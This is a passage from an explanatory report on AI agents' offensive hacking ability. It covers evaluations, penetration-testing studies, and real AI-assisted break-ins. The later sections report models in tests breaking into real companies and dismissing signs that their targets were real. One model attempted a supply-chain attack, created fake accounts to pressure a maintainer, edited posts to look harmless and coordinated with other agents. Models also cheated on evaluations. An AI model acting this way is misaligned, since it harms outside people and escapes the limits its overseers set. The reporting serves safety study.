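Forescout then used a more elaborate AI tool, which produced 72 alerts about a newer version of OpenNDS. The tool discarded 66 of them. Another AI agent, which could run the software and try to trigger the flaws, discarded four more. The remaining two were real and previously unknown. So a high rate of false reports need not create much work for people if an agent can test them on a running copy.

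Even Mythos Preview had modest results on curl, a data-transfer program that its developers had already checked with several AI tools. The model reported five flaws, but only one was real, and that one was minor. The lead developer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools, though the curl team said it gave few false reports.

Other critics suspect that the flaws Anthropic showcased were within reach of older or smaller models. AISLE, a security start-up, says that even some small open models can recognise several of them. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the blog *I've done some things*, describes a test built from nine flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Several other models could identify all nine when pointed at the right code and told what to look for.

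Pointing a model at the relevant code removes most of the search, so these results don't show that the other models would have found the flaws on their own. But a patient attacker could point a cheap model at each part of a program in turn, then use an automatic check to discard the false reports.

Developers in Project Glasswing have found many more flaws since they got the model. Across 21 large organisations, Epoch AI counted 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 average in April, and 262% more than that average in May. But the programme also provided up to $100 million in free AI use, and older models might have found many of these flaws with the same budget. Epoch AI therefore considers it well established that AI has become better at writing exploits, but much less certain that it has become better at finding flaws.

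Most of the evidence about Mythos Preview comes from Anthropic, which sells access to it. Anthropic couldn't publish details of most flaws while they remained unfixed. It published digital fingerprints of some reports so that it can later prove it had them in April, but the fingerprints don't show that the reports are correct. There is some outside evidence from ExploitBench, which checked the model's results and transcripts, and from AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which ran its own tests and also found that the model could exploit vulnerabilities autonomously.

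The choice of targets also inflates some scores. Without the two easiest flaws in the Firefox test, Mythos Preview still made some progress in 85.2% of attempts but got the program to run the model's code in only 4.4%, according to *Firefox 147*, another page of the online system card summary. Most of its 181 working exploits therefore probably relied on those two flaws. ExploitBench is less affected because it counts each flaw once.

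The Firefox test also lacked the browser's sandbox, which keeps an attacker who has taken over a web page away from the rest of the computer. The two Linux exploits that Carlini and colleagues explain in detail needed a permission that most well-protected machines don't grant. ExploitBench is again the best counterevidence, since the model exploited 21 of the 41 flaws with V8's own sandbox on. But V8 is only one part of Chrome, and taking it over is roughly like controlling a single browser tab.

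Carlini and colleagues expect AI to weaken protections that work mainly by making an attack tedious, because a model can get through tedious steps quickly. They still recommend protections that impose hard barriers. A test with protections off may be close to realistic for cars as weakly protected as the Jeep, or as the Tesla that Keen Security Lab attacked in 2016. The 2020 Leaf, with its signed firmware, was a harder target.

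## Tests of AI on complete network intrusions

An exploit may get an attacker into one computer, but the data or machinery he wants is often on another. To get there, he has to explore the network, collect passwords, find the next weak machine and do it all again. The Kaspersky researchers did this to get from a contractor's website to the servers that communicated with a manufacturer's cars.

### Why a chain is harder than its links

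An agent that succeeds at nearly all separate tasks can still fail most complete attacks. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and an agent has a 95% chance of completing each one. If the steps are independent and the agent gets one try at each, its chance of completing all of them is 0.95³², or about 19%.

Retries change this figure a lot. If the agent notices each failure and can try once more with the same odds, it gets stuck at a step only when both tries fail, which happens 0.25% of the time. With one retry per step, it completes the whole attack about 92% of the time (0.9975³²). With a second retry, that rises to 99.6%.

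These figures assume that failures are random, but many have a cause that persists on the next try. An agent that misunderstands a type of server will probably misunderstand it again. If half of the failures were like this, unlimited retries could raise the chance of success at each step to only 97.5%, and the agent would complete the attack about 44% of the time. To do better, it would have to recognise that its approach was wrong and find another.

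Older models were bad at carrying out complete network intrusions. According to AISI, a bigger budget rarely helped until recently because many models lost track of what they had done and recovered poorly from failures.

AISI's results also show that results on separate tasks can be a poor guide to performance on a full attack. In May 2026 it reported on six tasks that it estimated would each take a human expert at least eight hours. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed a limit on its budget. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, despite these similar results, Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts at a complete simulated attack and GPT-5.5 in three.

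Models may also have seen the answers to some separate tasks. Many of these tasks are "capture-the-flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a small system to find hidden text. People often publish their solutions. CTFusion, one of the tests in He, Dong and colleagues' *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), detected 71 cases of memorised answers, and success fell by 29% without them.

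### Two simulated networks

AISI built its own cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing attacks. The main one, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network with about 20 computers in four sections. Experts placed vulnerabilities in it that form a 32-step route from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

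The agent starts with access to the network and an instruction to attack it, then works alone. Its score is the number of steps it completes, usually averaged over ten attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes nine milestones in the attack, which show roughly where each model gets stuck.

An attempt ends when the agent has used 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that this many tokens cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

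The second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which runs machinery. It has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Cooling Tower is more like an attack on a car's driving controls than the first range is, because the attacker has to get from ordinary computers to ones that operate physical equipment.

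### From half the route to all of it

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attack on The Last Ones. The newest results are in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, published in July 2026 and updated in August. Kimi K3 is a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

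| Published | Model | Average steps, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Not given | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Not given | 6 of 10 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| July 2026 | The most capable US models | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

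In about three months, the best result rose from three complete attacks in ten attempts to seven. A small gain in reliability at each step could produce that increase. If all 32 steps were equally hard, an agent would need to complete each one about 96% of the time, including retries, to finish three attacks in ten, and about 99% of the time to finish seven. Ten attempts is also a small sample, so a model that succeeds seven times could have a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

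The steps are not equally hard, though. GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI says that stalling doesn't show whether a model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't sustain a long plan.

Kimi K3 took over the simulated company once, even though it did badly at writing exploits. In ExploitBench, which tests exploit writing on part of Chrome, it failed to gain full control with any of the 41 flaws. Presumably an attacker in a weakly defended network has easier ways to advance than writing a new browser exploit.

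If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds one time in ten would have about a 90% chance of completing at least one attack in 22 attempts. AISI can repeat attempts this way because each one starts on a fresh copy of the network. On a real network, failed attempts would leave traces, change passwords or lock accounts.

The first version of Mythos Preview never finished Cooling Tower. The model got stuck among the ordinary computers, so the result was little evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment. AISI reported in May that the newer version had completed the range in three out of ten attempts, the first success by any model.

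In their July assessment, AISI and CAISI switched off the US models' safeguards, which are on in the versions customers use. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and Moonshot had announced it would let anyone download the model.

### The effect of a bigger budget

No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes using a large token budget for either one long attempt, which gives the agent time to explore and correct its mistakes, or several short attempts, in the hope that one works. A long attempt suits a network intrusion better, because an agent that starts again has to repeat every step it already completed.

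Tasks that take people longer also require larger token budgets. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. A low token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and the agent may look incapable when it has only run out of tokens.

AISI measured this effect on its separate tasks by estimating the longest task, in hours of human work, that a model could complete 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about two hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the higher limit than older ones, so old tests with low limits also understate how fast AI has improved.

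AISI finds that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, which was also one of Heelan's conditions for automating a task. On a set of health questions, by contrast, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. During an intrusion, an agent can easily check whether a stolen password works, but if it searches a server and finds nothing, it can't easily tell whether it has missed something.

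### What the simulations leave out

The agent on The Last Ones starts inside the network, so it doesn't have to break in from the internet. Breaking into a carmaker's network could mean getting past a well-protected login page or tricking an employee.

The network's designers also built a way through it. In a real company's network, an agent could spend its whole budget on a dead end without knowing whether a better route existed.

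All four AI models tested in *RangeFactory* (August 2026) did much better when they received a list of the services to attack and their flaws. The test set has 1,148 simulated networks, each containing one of 287 chains of known flaws. Kimi K3 completed 55.7% of the attacks with the list and 15.4% without the list or any other hints. Enlarging the network around the attack route reduced every model's success rate by about 10 percentage points.

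The most important thing missing from AISI's ranges is defence. Nobody watches the network, no security software blocks the agent, and the agent faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm.

Alarms would undo some of the benefit of retries. If the agent with a 95% chance of success at each step could retry as often as it liked, it would nearly always complete all 32 steps. If one failed try in five led defenders to throw it out for good, it would complete them about 72% of the time. That figure would fall further if defenders also noticed some of its successful steps.

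AISI therefore concluded that its results apply to small, weakly defended networks, and announced in April and May that it would build ranges with active defences. A summary by AISI says that by July it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which is another weakness in its scores. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that some models searched the internet for solutions. A successful search could make a model look better at hacking than it is, though a real attacker could search too. AISI also disclosed that agents in one of its July tests had acted against real people and organisations.

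### Adding defences

Some tests include defences. PACEbench, a 2025 test, put a web application firewall, which filters suspicious requests, in front of some targets. All the agents scored zero on those tasks, according to the survey by He and colleagues.

Agents had improved by June 2026. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of ranges whose computers ran security software, they completed part of the attacks and sometimes got their malicious code past the defences by altering it. They were still far from reliable. They missed less obvious places to attack and often failed to make progress after the first break-in, and their results varied widely between runs. They also left signs that defenders could have noticed.

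AISI tried its own agents on a more realistic target, a copy of the cloud system its researchers work on. The copy contained no real data but had exactly the same defences as the original. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that an agent started with an ordinary researcher's access and had to reach information that a researcher shouldn't be able to read.

One model found a way to get at other users' work and data, using less than £150 in tokens. The attack combined five steps, and none of those users had to click on anything. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. AISI has since closed it.

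A basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the agent's activity. A more advanced system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to use other accounts' credentials. AISI doesn't report that anyone tried to stop the agent after an alarm, so the exercise tested only whether the defences would detect it.

The cloud test is in some ways better evidence than The Last Ones, because nobody had planted the flaws and AISI's staff didn't know this route existed. But it was much shorter, with five steps instead of 32. The agent again started with legitimate access, much as Curry did when he borrowed his mother's Subaru login.

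A harder test would include defenders who react during the attack. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes one such test, in which Claude Opus 4.6 runs both the attacker and a team of defenders, each securing its own machine. In May 2026, *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) still described agents' performance against responsive defences as a critical gap in the research.

### Agents and professionals on a university network

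Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems with permission and report what they find. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2026, first published in December 2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues compared ten of these professionals with AI agents on Stanford University's computer science network. People were using the network during the study, and it has about 8,000 computers and other devices.

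The researchers paid each professional $2,000, gave them a student's level of access and asked them to work for at least ten hours. They also tested six existing agent systems and one of their own, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, one AI agent creates and supervises others for particular jobs, and another checks their findings before they are submitted. ARTEMIS ran up to eight of the supervised agents at once and kept notes so that it could work for many hours.

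The researchers scored each valid finding for its seriousness and technical difficulty, with extra credit for exploiting the flaw. They tested two versions of ARTEMIS, one using only GPT-5 and one using a mix of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

| Participant | Reports | Valid reports | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
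| Second professional | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten professionals. Its rank depends somewhat on the scoring, which the researchers acknowledge is subjective. One professional had 13 valid findings and ARTEMIS had nine, but the professional ranked lower because their findings were simpler.

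Most of the existing systems did poorly. Claude Code and another system refused the task, and a third stalled while exploring the network. *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* (Jones, 2025) reports that Codex stopped after 17 minutes. ARTEMIS used some of the same models without any refusals, so the software and instructions around a model greatly affected both what it could do and whether it refused.

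ARTEMIS also made more false reports than the professionals, eight of whom made none. Nearly a fifth of the reports from its better version were wrong, as were almost half of those from the other version. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password, but the website had only sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen at once.

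ARTEMIS had trouble with graphical interfaces more generally. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw they could exploit through a remote-control page for some Windows machines, while ARTEMIS reported only minor problems with the page and moved on. But both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that none of the professionals got into. Modern browsers refused to open the server's web page, and ARTEMIS used a text-based tool instead.

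The researchers then gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws that it had missed. With enough help, it found each of them at least once. The researchers concluded that ARTEMIS had more trouble recognising where a flaw might be than exploiting it. This fits the large effect that the list of flaws had in *RangeFactory*.

The study's summary compares $18 an hour for ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional. The $18 version used only GPT-5 and ranked behind half of the professionals. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost as much as a professional. Both ARTEMIS figures cover only the use of the models, not the work of the people who built ARTEMIS or monitored it.

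### How alone was ARTEMIS?

Jones writes that ARTEMIS worked "fully autonomously over a 10 hour period without human oversight", but according to the paper he co-wrote, a member of the research team watched the agents at all times and could stop them. The university's IT staff, who knew about the test, also monitored the network and manually approved suspicious actions that their defences would otherwise have blocked.

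The observers never had to stop an agent, and the paper doesn't report that anyone told ARTEMIS what to try next. The approvals matter more because they were human decisions, made during the attack, that removed an obstacle a criminal's agent would have met. The professionals had the same advantage, so comparing them with ARTEMIS is fair, but neither result shows who would have succeeded against defenders trying to keep them out.

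The study also didn't require a complete intrusion. Participants earned points for separate flaws. ARTEMIS usually reported a flaw and moved on, while the best professionals were more likely to use one to get further into the network. The study therefore showed that an agent could find and exploit flaws among thousands of real machines, while the test in which an agent completed a long attack, The Last Ones, used about 20 simulated machines.

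The models in ARTEMIS date from 2025 and are far behind those of late 2026. Better models would probably make fewer of its mistakes, especially with graphical interfaces. With only ten professionals and one network, the study is too small for reliable statistics, so it is hard to say how better models would rank against people. The professionals also had less than the one or two weeks they normally get for such a job.

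### Does AI only reason about attacks in text?

For the most part, the first systems built on language models could describe an attack but couldn't carry one out. Sceptics have argued that this is true of language models in general. PentestGPT, an early example that He and colleagues discuss, suggested the next step, and a person had to run the commands and type in the results.

The claim in this form is now wrong. On The Last Ones, agents ran the commands and completed all 32 steps on their own. They had to discover the network's computers and passwords as they went, so a fixed plan would have been of little use. ARTEMIS did similar work on real machines, though with the IT staff's approvals. AISI's cloud agent found a route that AISI's own engineers had not known about.

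These results matter even though the model produces only text, because when software runs that text as commands, the effect on the target is the same as if a person had typed them.

AI agents have still not been shown to break reliably into well-defended networks on their own. No agent in these tests started outside the network, found its own way in and completed a long attack while people tried to stop it. The failures in *AgentCyberRange* suggest that defences still make a difference. But most of the tests had no responsive defenders, and those with the best results used models that Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced, so the tests can't show that a current agent would fail.

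## AI in break-ins at real organisations

The owners of the networks in those tests had all agreed to the attacks. Since 2025, AI agents have also broken into organisations that hadn't agreed to it. Spies or criminals started some of these attacks. Others began when researchers were measuring how well a model could hack and didn't intend it to attack a real company.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

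In mid-September 2025, Anthropic found that someone was using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of them.

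The attackers had written software that ran several copies of Claude at once, kept track of what each had found and let an attack resume days later. For the hacking itself, they mostly used standard open-source penetration-testing tools and wrote little malicious software of their own.

People chose the targets. Claude then mapped each network, looked for flaws and wrote exploits, but a person had to give approval before Claude attacked, before it used stolen passwords to get further into the network, and before it took data out. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours getting into a network, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude worked through a database for 2 to 6 hours, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes deciding what to take.

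Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Measured by time alone, the AI's share in Anthropic's two examples would be about 95%, so the estimate presumably counts other human work too. Neither figure is a good measure of autonomy, because a person who spends two minutes deciding whether to attack a government agency has still made the most important decision. The campaign therefore falls just short of the level at which a person names a target and an AI agent does the rest.

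The approvals may have been a formality, since ten minutes isn't long to check four hours of work. But the group had good reason to keep them, because Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic says the attackers had to check every result, and considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. An agent could check some of these claims itself, for example by trying a password, but it would find it harder to tell whether a document was secret.

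Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces that other companies could look for in their own networks. Some outside security researchers criticised the report for this and doubted the 80% to 90% figure. The figure also covers only what the attackers did through Claude, because Anthropic couldn't see the rest. If they spent days working with other tools, the human share would be larger than Anthropic estimated.

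### A zero-day that Google linked to AI

The spies relied little on advanced exploits. On 11 May 2026, Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminals had a zero-day, and judged that they had used AI both to find the flaw and to build the exploit. According to Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026), the flaw let an attacker bypass the second login check in a widely used open-source tool for administering computers. Google caught the criminals before they used the exploit on a large scale.

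The type of flaw is consistent with Google's judgement. HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* describes it as a logic error in which the programmers wrote an unjustified assumption about trust into the code. Traditional automated tools might miss such an error, but a language model can find it, as Mythos Preview did with similar flaws.

A human expert could also notice the flaw, so the flaw alone doesn't show that AI found it. Google didn't identify the model, but didn't think it was its own Gemini. This suggests that Google was working from the exploit and not from a record of the criminals' prompts. An exploit may show signs that a language model wrote it, but a person could have found the flaw unaided and then asked a model to write the code. The evidence that AI built the exploit is therefore probably stronger than the evidence that it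 discovered the flaw.

Expert Insights describes criminals who developed the exploit with a chatbot's help, though some headlines called it "AI-developed", which could suggest that no people were involved. On Expert Insights' description, people gave AI tasks and decided what to do with the results, much like the contestants in Berlin the same month. It is unclear how much help the criminals needed.

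### The amateur who left his records behind

In June 2026, the security researchers OALABS described a case with much better evidence. A hacker had left the logs of his work with AI agents on a server he had broken into, and the server's operator found them and passed them on, according to *How a Non-Expert Hacker Compromised 14 Companies Using Claude and Codex*. The logs covered more than 1,000 sessions with agents including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

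The hacker had little technical skill, but AI made up for this in the break-ins. TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* reports that he gave the agents vague requests, and that they explored the targets, wrote the exploits and collected the data. He got into 14 companies this way. He also made a beginner's mistake in covering his tracks, and the logs revealed his identity and his location in Addis Ababa.

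This was closer to the level at which a person names the goal and an agent does the rest, and BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* describes the agents as working with little input from the hacker. But there were 1,000 sessions, or more than 70 per company, although he probably spent many of them on targets he never got into. If he started each session himself, he came back often, even if only to tell an agent to carry on. The attacks weren't strictly autonomous, but the decisions he made don't seem to have required expertise.

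That is a bigger change than the 2025 campaign, in which a well-funded, professional group used AI to do more of what it could presumably do already. It also fits Anthropic's finding that engineers without security training could get a working exploit from Mythos Preview overnight. The 14 companies may have been easy targets, though, since an attacker with time to spare can try one company after another and pursue only those he can get into.

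Other attackers used AI in similar ways that winter. Frank on Fraud's *Hacker With No Skills Used AI To Break Into 600 Companies* describes a man who used DeepSeek and Claude to attack more than 600 corporate firewalls in 55 countries within 39 days. Amazon's security team reported the attacks in February 2026. Barrientos's *Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Breach Multiple Government Agencies* describes one person who broke into nine Mexican agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. Claude ran about 75% of the commands in that attack, but that figure, like the share of work in the espionage campaign, doesn't show whether the person or the AI decided what to do next.

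### Claude's break-ins during tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had, without being told to, broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models had been taking a cybersecurity test in an isolated environment, and had first used a zero-day vulnerability to get out of it. This prompted Anthropic to check its own tests, Fortune (2026) reports.

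Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs that found three cases in which Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic found a fourth case in August, in a set of runs that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other cases as serious.

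All four cases began with a capture-the-flag exercise that had a fictional target and came from the same outside testing company, Irregular. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but not given any limits on where it could look. It did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Unlike OpenAI's models, Claude therefore didn't have to break out of its test environment to get online.

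| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, took login details and user data, and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
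| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, then used stolen login details to get into a security company's database | Considered that it might be on the real internet, concluded that it wasn't, and continued |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

In the three cases it disclosed in July, Anthropic says Claude used only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and pages that required no login. Shah and Curry found weaknesses of this kind on carmakers' servers.

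The agents in the simulated networks had faced no active defences. In the real break-ins, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations by the time it wrote its July account, and neither had detected the intrusion. This doesn't show how Claude would do against a company that was watching closely, but it does show that an attacker doesn't always have to be quiet.

The Mythos 5 case also shows how persistent an agent can be. To publish its package on the registry where most Python programmers get their software, the model needed an account, which required an email address. It tried to get an email address using a phone number, but found no free phone service, so it tried to find money to pay for one. When that failed, it got an email address another way. The runs in the four cases each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

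The package was online for about an hour before the registry's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems installed it in that time. One was a scanner that a security company used to check new packages for malicious code, and that installation gave Mythos 5 the company's login details. The model had not chosen this company as a target and had no information that it existed. Nobody could have predicted the victim from the exercise's instructions alone.

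### Anthropic's change of mind

In July, Anthropic attributed these cases more to a badly configured test than to the models' own failings. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, and mostly treated what they found as part of it. The company was also somewhat reassured that its newest model, the internal research model, had stopped on its own.

By September, Anthropic no longer accepted this explanation for the three cases it had studied, and thought it had trusted the models' stated beliefs too much. Mythos 5 had seen a great deal of evidence that it was on the real internet, but kept finding reasons to dismiss it. Early on, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong. It then concluded that the environment must be staged, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026, which was the correct year.

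To test whether this was an honest mistake, Anthropic's researchers showed individual results from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the task. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The researchers also restarted the attack from various points with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous.

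The research model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring after Anthropic repeated parts of that run, because the model usually continued the attack. Opus 4.7 had eventually recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In replays, it attacked much less often when there were signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the problem that could be solved only by going beyond what the instructions allowed. Mythos 5 took a seriously harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did this only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated, so it's hard to know what they would do to a real company.

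Anthropic's researchers found no sign in any of these cases that a model had a goal of its own or was trying to avoid oversight. The models were trying to finish the exercise. The company says the filters on its general-release model, Fable 5, would have blocked the three main incidents. These accounts come from Anthropic, which made the models, but it has agreed to give METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation, access to the records and its staff.

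### A real software project in a British test

AISI had a similar problem in the same month, though it had deliberately left the internet connection open so that agents could download the tools they needed. It also ran the agents with the developers' misuse filters switched off, as in earlier tests. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets under these conditions.

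According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute tested seven models in 122 runs while comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the real internet that the test was not meant to include. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them, in one of its 35 runs. Mythos 5 took the other 17, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

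In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means altering software to reach the people who use it. The model had searched the internet for a way into the simulated network and settled on an open-source project unrelated to the test. It submitted a malicious change to the project, then created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. It also tried to get other people's AI coding tools to run harmful instructions. When someone publicly questioned the change, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

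The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. AISI found no real-world harm, but it thinks only human vigilance prevented harm in several cases. In the test break-ins Anthropic disclosed, models got into companies through weak technical defences, whereas this attack relied on deceiving a person and failed.

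The model also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. Nobody had asked the agents to cooperate, and each was supposed to be taking the test separately.

These activities took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving one of its systems, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch what agents did during a test. It has since checked about 40,000 records of older tests for similar behaviour, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports.

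AISI's instructions were also partly to blame. They didn't tell the agent to stay off the internet or to leave real people alone, and in some runs an error led it to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended limits. But Mythos 5 also went beyond those limits in runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended, so the error can't explain all of its behaviour.

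### Would it do it again?

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI's researchers replayed the attack on the software project. Agents that work on long tasks periodically replace their full record with a summary. The researchers took such a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change, edited it and let the model continue from it. A simulator without internet access produced the results of the model's actions.

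The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, or that the model was on the real internet. Mythos 5 kept attacking in every run. Yet once they had added about four of these, it usually acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person.

Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs when it had all 16 pieces of information and an explicit instruction not to attack. The researchers count preparing an attack as continuing it, so these figures don't mean that the model would have finished the attack every time. They also note that an operator would normally put such an instruction in the original prompt, where it might influence the model more.

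The researchers created 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to find out whether the problem went beyond one project and one model. Each challenge began with a message describing failed attempts to solve it. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Developer | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
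| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

These rates come from a situation chosen to bring out this behaviour. In the original test, where an agent had not necessarily failed before, Mythos 5 acted outside the limits in about a fifth of its runs, and most of those actions were less serious. The scenario also matters a lot for the newer models. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never delivered malicious code here, but they took harmful actions about 30% of the time in Anthropic's version, which had no permitted solution.

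Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 did much better, but were also more likely to suspect that somebody was testing their alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from a better ability to recognise the test.

Among OpenAI's models, by contrast, attempts rose from none by GPT-5.5 to nearly a third of runs by GPT-6 Astra. That result is also uncertain, because GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated. AISI stresses in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that all of this model's attacks took place in simulation.

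Even GPT-5.5's score of zero isn't very reassuring, because when it gave up on an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 did the same, whereas Opus 5 and several others mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or outside the task. A model that stops only because it can't create an account might attack if it became more capable or the target were easier to reach.

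### Less direction, but a setting built for attack

The spies and the amateur hacker kept making decisions during their attacks, but in the tests, no person made a decision between the initial instruction and the break-in. The break-ins in the tests were therefore autonomous in the strict sense. In several of them, the AI also chose the real target. Anthropic's staff did not pick the company that their research model found among 9,000 others, and AISI's staff did not pick the open-source project. Opus 4.7 went after the wrong company because of the company's name, which was more a case of mistaken identity than a choice.

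But people had prepared all of these runs for hacking. They told the model to break into something, gave it tools and many hours to work, and switched off the filters that customers normally face. They did not intend it to attack anyone outside the exercise. These cases are therefore strong evidence that an agent can carry out a real break-in alone once someone has told it to hack, but much weaker evidence that a model would start one during an ordinary task such as bookkeeping. Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and AISI found no clear sign of it outside tests.

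A criminal would want to reproduce most of this setting, apart from the mistakes. The hardest part would be getting a capable model without working safeguards. AISI and Anthropic had such models because they were authorised testers. That obstacle is smaller with models that anyone can download and run on their own computers, such as Kimi K3, which once took over AISI's simulated company.

Besides the cases involving Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, Järviniemi and colleagues list incidents involving models from Meta and Google. In one of them, Google's model got into three outside systems. An agent's two-week attack on a European telecom company also came to light later in the year. In October, AISI and Anthropic published their longer investigations of the July incident, and neither describes a model reaching a car or a carmaker's servers. Anthropic's list of the sectors that the Chinese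 group first targeted doesn't include carmakers.

The AI agents reached websites, databases, company networks and a code repository, all of which they could attack over the internet with ordinary software tools. A carmaker's customer servers are a similar kind of target. None of these agents had to extract firmware from a device or send messages through a gateway to a machine that moves, such as a car.

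## AI working on firmware, hardware and vehicle networks

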